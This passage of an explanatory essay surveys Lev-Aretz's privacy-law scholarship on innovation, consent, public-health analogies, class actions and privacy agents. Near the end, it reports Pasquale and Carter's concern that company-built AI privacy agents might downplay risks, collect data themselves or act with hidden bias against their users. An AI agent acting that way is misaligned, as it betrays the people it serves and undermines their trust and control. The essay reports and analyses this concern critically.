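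This reply is convincing for a single emergency, when the data exist and people are trapped under buildings, but less so for a permanent rule, because companies will anticipate it. A company that can point to its disaster maps has a better argument for keeping everyone's location history, and her time limit covers the reused data but not the company's own records. It will be hard to keep the two projects as separate as she hoped.

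### Do privacy rules stifle innovation?

Privacy rules might block useful data philanthropy. Technology companies and their allies make the broader claim that privacy regulation stifles innovation in general. The policy analysts Adam Thierer and Ryan Hagemann, for example, argued that rules on data from driverless cars would raise costs for start-ups and deprive consumers of new products. In *Privacy Regulation and Innovation Policy*, Lev-Aretz and Strandburg (2020) examined whether there is any general reason to believe this claim. Katherine Strandburg is a law professor at NYU who directs the Information Law Institute, where Lev-Aretz had been a postdoctoral fellow. The two scholars set out the underlying theory in a companion essay, *Regulation and Innovation*.

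In the theory, a company decides which products to develop based on what it expects customers to want and how much of the return it expects to keep. Either expectation can lead the market away from what would be best for society.

Problems of the first kind, failures of demand, are the usual justification for regulation. The authors found several in markets for personal data. A person who shares a contact list also exposes the people on it, who have no practical way to act together against this. Most users don't know what a company will do with their data, or find it too much trouble to learn. Aggregation makes all of this worse, since pieces of information that seem harmless separately can reveal a lot together.

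The second kind are failures of appropriability, a term for how far an innovator can capture the returns on an innovation. Lev-Aretz and Strandburg thought that with personal data, innovators more often capture too much than too little. Patents and copyright exist to address the opposite problem, in which competitors copy a new product and leave its inventor with too little. A company can keep its data secret. Trade secret law normally tolerates this because competitors are free to discover the same thing for themselves, but a newcomer can't recreate ten years of other people's search histories. Large collections are also worth more than small ones, and services with many users attract more users. Companies that already have the data are therefore likely to be overpaid for innovations that use that data.

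An invented example shows how the two failures combine. A company with a navigation app has $10 million to spend on one of two projects. The first is a better route planner, worth $20 million to drivers, but the company expects to earn only $12 million from it because competitors would soon copy it. The second is advertising based on drivers' location histories. Advertisers would pay $18 million for this, and the company would keep all of it because nobody else has the histories. Drivers would lose privacy worth $12 million to them, but few would notice, so the loss would not affect the company's earnings.

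After subtracting the $10 million cost, society gains $10 million from the route planner and loses $4 million from the advertising. The company makes a profit of $2 million on the route planner and $8 million on the advertising, so it builds the advertising. Suppose a legislature considers two privacy rules. One requires a $3 million audit of every new product. The other requires companies to delete location histories after 30 days, so advertisers will pay only $11 million.

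| Rule | Profit from route planner | Profit from advertising | What the company builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $2 million | $8 million | Advertising |
| Audit of every new product | –$1 million | $5 million | Advertising |
| Deletion after 30 days | $2 million | $1 million | Route planner |

The audit rule has the effect the industry warns about. The company still builds the harmful product, while a start-up that has no location histories, and so could build only the route planner, now builds nothing. The deletion rule leads the company to fund the better project instead. It also makes it easier for a newcomer to compete in advertising, since 30 days of data are much easier to match than ten years. These outcomes illustrate Lev-Aretz and Strandburg's claim that a privacy rule's effect on innovation depends on its details, and that some privacy rules might correct failures of appropriability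 as well as failures of demand.

In an earlier draft, *Better Together* (2019), they also answered two general arguments against regulation. The first is that a rule has reduced some kind of innovation. They replied that this is often the rule's purpose, and that investors can move their money to other projects. The second is that nobody can predict where innovation will lead, so it is safer to leave the market alone. They did not think this justified the status quo, and the long-term results of an unregulated market are no easier to predict.

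The authors concluded that there is no basis for opposing all privacy regulation, and that lawmakers should judge each proposal on its merits. They did not claim that such regulation is generally good for innovation. The theory supports this modest conclusion well, but applying it to an actual law is much harder, because somebody has to estimate numbers like the ones in the example. The authors deliberately took no position on how to measure social welfare.

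Later research on the GDPR makes the industry's claim look stronger than Lev-Aretz and Strandburg suggested. The economist Joel Waldfogel discussed one paper, "GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps", in a June 2022 Technology Policy Institute interview, *Joel Waldfogel on Privacy and Innovation*. He and three co-authors found that the law led about a third of the apps in the Google Play store to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Lev-Aretz and Strandburg could reply that the number of apps is a poor measure of their value, and that some of the missing ones may have existed mainly to collect data. But the economists also estimated that users lost substantially from having fewer apps. They did not put a value on the privacy that users gained, so their study can't settle whether the law did more good than harm.

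## The case against consent as the basis of privacy law

In 2016 Lev-Aretz still thought that a borrower could reasonably agree to give a lender personal data in return for a cheaper loan. Over the next decade she turned against consent as the basis of privacy law. The argument began with the question of why people who say they value their privacy give it up so easily.

### People watching people

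Scholars call this mismatch the privacy paradox. Most Facebook users, for example, stayed on the site after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Lev-Aretz offered an explanation in an October 2018 talk to NYU's Privacy Research Group. Kyung Song, a law student, wrote up the talk in *Redefining Privacy Invasion to Involve a Human Element on Both Ends* (JIPEL, 2018).

According to JIPEL, Lev-Aretz suggested that when people say they care about privacy, they are thinking of one human watching another. When they use an app, they assume that nobody is watching, or that an algorithm is watching and sees only a data point. She asked whether the audience would put a human in their bedroom instead of an Alexa.

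Lev-Aretz proposed to define a privacy violation in the same way, as something one person does to another. Software that collects data points on many people would not violate their privacy, and neither would an Alexa that records and analyzes its owner. A Facebook employee who used the company's data to stalk women might well violate their privacy, depending on the context. She thought this definition would resolve the paradox, since the worry and the behavior concern different things. She also hoped it would make people less weary of privacy and leave more attention for other problems with information.

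The published version, "Nobody is Watching Me", appeared in the *Virginia Journal of Law and Technology* in 2022. Its subtitle calls for "human-centric privacy and humanless information protection", which suggests that data handled only by machines would get a separate kind of protection rather than none.

Under the definition in the talk, Lenddo's software could read a borrower's messages and lower a friend's score without violating anyone's privacy, as long as no employee looked. Lev-Aretz and Geslevich Packin had treated the use of friends' data as a serious privacy problem. No longer calling it one is harmless if another law covers the software, but otherwise it gives companies a convenient defense.

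Song raised a different objection. People may not notice the harm when a machine collects their data, and the data can still reach humans later, as happened to users of the affair site Ashley Madison. Machine collection could then count as the first step toward one person violating another's privacy.

The privacy scholar Daniel Solove doubts that the privacy paradox exists. In *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021), he argues that what people do with particular data in a particular setting is weak evidence of how much they value privacy in general. He also argues that managing one's own privacy is an endless job that nobody can do thoroughly. Solove and Lev-Aretz disagree about how people think, but both deny that careless clicking proves indifference to privacy.

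### Who gets the blame

Lev-Aretz developed the case against consent further with Aileen Nielsen, then a visiting assistant professor at Harvard Law School. Their article "Privacy Notice and the Blame Game", which Baruch College lists under 2025, argues that the law relieves companies of accountability by expecting consumers to find their way through a maze of privacy policies.

Very few users read what they agree to. Pasquale and Carter (2025), in *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, cite a study in which only about 0.2 percent of software buyers opened the license agreement for at least one second. They also cite an estimate that reading privacy policies would take the average person 40 minutes a day. In a 2019 case against Facebook, a federal court in California wrote that state law "requires the Court to pretend that users actually read" the terms,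 although everyone knew that virtually none had.

Users also blame themselves. In *‘It’s My Fault for Posting in the First Place’*, Liao and Fite describe how people condemn a company after a data breach but also fault its users for trusting it and posting there. A survey that Lev-Aretz and Nielsen cite found that more than half of Americans did not want to lose control of their information but believed they already had. Such resignation would explain much of the privacy paradox without any theory about who is watching.

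### Tobacco, processed food and opioids

In *Privacy as a Matter of Public Health*, Lev-Aretz and Nielsen (2024) argue that privacy law is repeating a mistake public health has made several times. The government informs people about a harmful product, leaves the choice to them, and holds them responsible for the result.

Tobacco companies knew for decades that smoking was addictive and dangerous, denied it in public, and described smoking as a personal choice. The first lawsuits, from 1954 to 1973, mostly failed because smokers could not prove what had caused their illness. A second wave, from 1983 to 1991, often failed because courts held that smokers had accepted the risk. After 1994, states sued to recover their Medicaid costs, and internal documents exposed the deception. In a 1998 settlement, the companies agreed to pay the states more than $200 billion and to restrict their marketing.

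Congress required nutrition labels on processed food in 1990, and the industry then lobbied for laws to protect it from lawsuits over diet-related illness. One congressman said that such a bill was about "self-responsibility", not whether fast food causes obesity. Purdue Pharma sold OxyContin as less addictive than other opioids although it knew that it was not. Patients had doctors to advise them, but the doctors were misinformed too. The death rate from opioid overdoses rose almost sixfold between 1999 and 2017.

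Lev-Aretz and Nielsen find eight parallels with the technology industry. A few large companies dominate the market, know far more about the product than their customers do, and resist regulation. The harm usually comes late and affects only some users, so it is hard to trace. Someone whose identity is stolen after five data breaches can't easily show which breach caused it. Federal regulators react slowly, so states and cities act first, and children get protection before anyone else. Plaintiffs have also begun to borrow from the earlier cases. School districts are suing social media companies for creating a public nuisance, a theory that lets governments claim for costs to the public without tracing each person's injury.

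The parallel with tobacco that most weakens the case for consent is harm to other people. The World Health Organization attributes 8 million deaths a year to tobacco, about 1.3 million of them among nonsmokers who breathed other people's smoke. Similarly, a person who shares data exposes friends and relatives, as Lev-Aretz and Strandburg had argued. A clearer privacy policy can't help people who never saw it and were never asked to consent.

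Addiction is a weaker parallel. Some apps may be addictive, but many companies that collect personal data, such as car makers, don't depend on addiction. The authors recognize the problem and argue that public health measures don't require addiction or corporate wrongdoing. Cities add fluoride to drinking water, and regulators ban the chemical BPA from baby bottles, because it would be unreasonable to expect each person to study the question. These examples seem to support the argument better than tobacco does, since they don't require showing that technology companies are as bad as cigarette makers.

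### From analogy to epidemic

The article ranks its proposals by how closely they tie privacy to public health. At the cautious end, privacy remains a separate value and its advocates only borrow methods from public health. A levy on data collection, modeled on tobacco and sugar taxes, would discourage collection and fund help for people harmed by other people's sharing. Auditors would check algorithms for unequal effects on different groups. A "Personal Data FDA" would review data practices on consumers' behalf, much as the Food and Drug Administration reviews drugs. Another proposal is to learn from the Amish, who consider how a new technology would affect their community before adopting it.

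Some laws already work this way. Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act of 2024 forbids companies to sell sensitive data even if the consumer agrees.

In the middle of the scale, privacy violations count as a cause of ill health, mainly through stress, anxiety and depression. The evidence for this is strongest for people who have suffered severe violations, such as victims of identity theft or migrants under electronic monitoring. There is much less evidence on the ordinary tracking behind online advertising, which is what most privacy policies are about.

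Public health is in some ways an odd model for privacy, because it relies on collecting data about whole populations. In the 1980s many jurisdictions required doctors to report people with HIV by name, and some people lost jobs, homes or insurance when their status became known. Lev-Aretz and Nielsen reply that public health depends on privacy, because people who fear exposure avoid clinics or give false answers.

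In the most extreme version, governments would treat privacy violations as an epidemic, monitoring them continuously, stepping in before harm occurs, and paying for the effort with emergency funds. The authors call this a thought experiment and concede that it is more likely than not a "long shot".

They also say that a public health approach would reduce the need to agree on a definition of privacy, which courts and scholars have never done. This may be true of an awareness campaign, but it is less plausible for the levy and the new agency. Health officials can count cases of lung cancer, and the FDA can assess whether a drug works and how many patients it harms. But an official setting a tax on data, or refusing permission for a new use of it, needs some measure of harm, and the article doesn't provide one. The 2018 definition would not help, because it excludes most of what the agency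 would regulate.

### Paternalism and better notices

These proposals would override some people's choices. The economist Edward Glaeser has argued that human irrationality may be a reason for government to make fewer decisions on people's behalf. Lev-Aretz and Nielsen answer that the harms in their cases are probably too extreme for Glaeser's models. They add that Glaeser was especially worried about soft paternalism, such as official campaigns to stigmatize a habit, while many of their proposals are outright rules. They leave a full answer to later work.

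They also point out that Glaeser accepted tobacco as a likely success for paternalism, since smoking per person fell by half after the Surgeon General's warning in the 1960s. But this example is awkward for them because a warning is a kind of notice, and according to Glaeser, tobacco taxes changed little in the early years of the decline. They see the warning as useful preparation for the stricter laws that followed, but it also suggests that telling people about a risk can work better than critics of notice usually allow.

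Ryan Calo defended notice on similar grounds in *Against Notice Skepticism* (2012). He thought critics had given up on notice too early because they assumed it had to consist of words or symbols. A product can also inform people through the experience of using it, which Calo calls "visceral" notice. Sovern, in *Calo’s Against Notice Skepticism*, quotes the example of a rule that phone cameras must make a shutter sound, so that people nearby know someone is taking a picture.

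This fits well with Lev-Aretz's 2018 talk. If people relax because nobody seems to be watching, a device that made them feel watched might change their behavior. But it would not help people who have no real alternative to the service, or friends whose data are shared along with the user's.

Susser (2019), in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, takes a position between the two, arguing that disclosures are valuable even if consent frameworks aren't. Lev-Aretz and Nielsen's own history gives this some support, because many of the lawsuits they describe accused companies of deception, and a court can compare a published privacy policy with what the company did.

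Like Lev-Aretz and Nielsen, Solove and Hartzog (2024) argue that privacy law should control how companies collect and use data instead of relying on individual choice. In an interview quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2024), Hartzog described this as placing "affirmative substantive obligations" on the companies. Lev-Aretz and Nielsen mainly add a history of how similar industries escaped such obligations, and for how long.

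### The Chrome class action

Consent can also protect a company after users go to court. Lev-Aretz made this argument in *Clicking ‘I agree’ online lets data in and keeps lawyers out*, a sole-authored opinion article published in The Hill in 2025. Chrome users had sued Google, alleging that it collected their personal data even though they had chosen not to sync the browser with a Google account. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in Northern California, ruled that the users could not sue as a group because they had seen different privacy terms or understood them differently, so the court could not decide for all of them at once whether they had consented.

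Lev-Aretz accepted that this followed the established rule, which requires the members of a class to share a legal or factual question. She objected to how the rule combines with the law of consent. A click counts as agreement when a company collects data, no matter what the user read or understood, but when users sue together, the court asks what each of them saw and understood. She called this "privacy law's great bait-and-switch", and Baruch lists a law review article of that name as in progress.

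The practical effect is large because people almost never bring privacy lawsuits alone. The harm to one person is usually too small, or too hard to put a dollar value on, to justify hiring a lawyer. If a million users each lost $20 worth of privacy, the total loss would be $20 million, but no single user would pay a lawyer to recover $20.

The charge of inconsistency is less certain than the article suggests. By Lev-Aretz's own account, the judge decided whether the users could sue together, not whether their clicks were valid consent. If the users saw different terms, it is reasonable to say that they did not all agree to the same thing. The contrast is sharper when the Chrome ruling is compared with the 2019 Facebook case, in which the court had to pretend that everyone had read the same contract. Using that pretense to decide what users agreed to, then dropping it when they sue together,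 favors the company even if each judge applied the rules correctly.

Lev-Aretz would prefer that privacy protection not depend on whether users click to agree. Failing that, she wants courts to treat users' individual circumstances consistently, instead of considering them only when this helps the company.

### Privacy agents

States have meanwhile tried to make it easier for individuals to exercise privacy choices. Lev-Aretz and Nielsen study the result in "Privacy Agents", an unfinished article whose abstract appears on the Baruch site. A privacy agent is software that expresses or exercises a person's privacy choices for them. Lev-Aretz and Nielsen describe Global Privacy Control (GPC) as the only one in active use.

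Global Privacy Control (GPC) is a browser setting or add-on. The user turns it on once, and the browser then sends every website a signal that they do not want their data sold. Some state laws require companies to treat the signal as a valid opt-out. It replaces hundreds of separate opt-out forms, though it does not negotiate or make decisions. California's privacy law also forbids companies to discriminate against consumers who use their rights, so a company can't simply turn away people who send the signal. A 2025 California law is due to require browsers to offer such a setting from January 2027.

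The two authors followed GPC over time and found consumers "not only willing but eager" to adopt it, contrary to what they expected from earlier privacy research. The abstract gives no figures, and people who install a privacy tool are presumably more concerned about privacy than most. GPC mostly stops data sales between companies' computers, in which no human watches anyone. If people only minded being watched by other humans, they would have little reason to want it. Their eagerness fits better with Solove's view of the privacy paradox, that people do care but can't keep up with the work of managing their privacy.

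Lev-Aretz and Nielsen don't expect the success to last. They call the present situation a "dynamic disequilibrium" in which policymakers admit that people can't manage their own privacy but hesitate to shift the responsibility to companies. Companies have not yet pushed back against GPC, but the authors think they will. Lev-Aretz and Nielsen regard privacy agents as a compromise that preserves the fiction of individual control while making it less burdensome.

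The state laws define these agents broadly, mostly without naming a particular technology. The authors therefore think the laws may already cover AI agents that manage a person's privacy and perhaps negotiate over it, although legislators probably had simple browser signals in mind. An AI agent could do far more for its user than GPC, but it would also be harder to inspect and might not act in the user's interest.

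Pasquale and Carter examine that danger in more detail by imagining an agent that briefly interviews its user about privacy, then accepts or rejects companies' terms on the user's behalf. They expect companies that depend on data to build their own agents, which might play down the risks of bad terms or collect data themselves. App stores could rank these agents above stricter ones. GPC is less exposed to this problem because it sends only one fixed message, so a user can check fairly easily whether it works. An AI agent has to make judgments, and a slight bias in them would be hard to detect.

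Their proposed safeguards include licensing the agents, imposing a legal duty of loyalty to the user, and having the government provide or subsidize trustworthy ones. Federal and state statutes already let software form binding contracts for people but don't settle who pays when an agent agrees to something by mistake.

Even a perfectly loyal agent might sell its user's data for too little. Pasquale and Carter give the example of a bank that offers customers a small discount for permission to track what they do in other apps. An agent might accept because its user likes discounts. Once enough customers have agreed, the bank has an extremely valuable picture of their lives, for which it has paid each of them very little. Pasquale and Carter suggest requiring companies to pay people about two-thirds of what their data are worth, though they admit that the value would be disputed. They consider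 privacy agents a second-best solution and think strong regulation might well be better, but they see almost no chance of it at the federal level.
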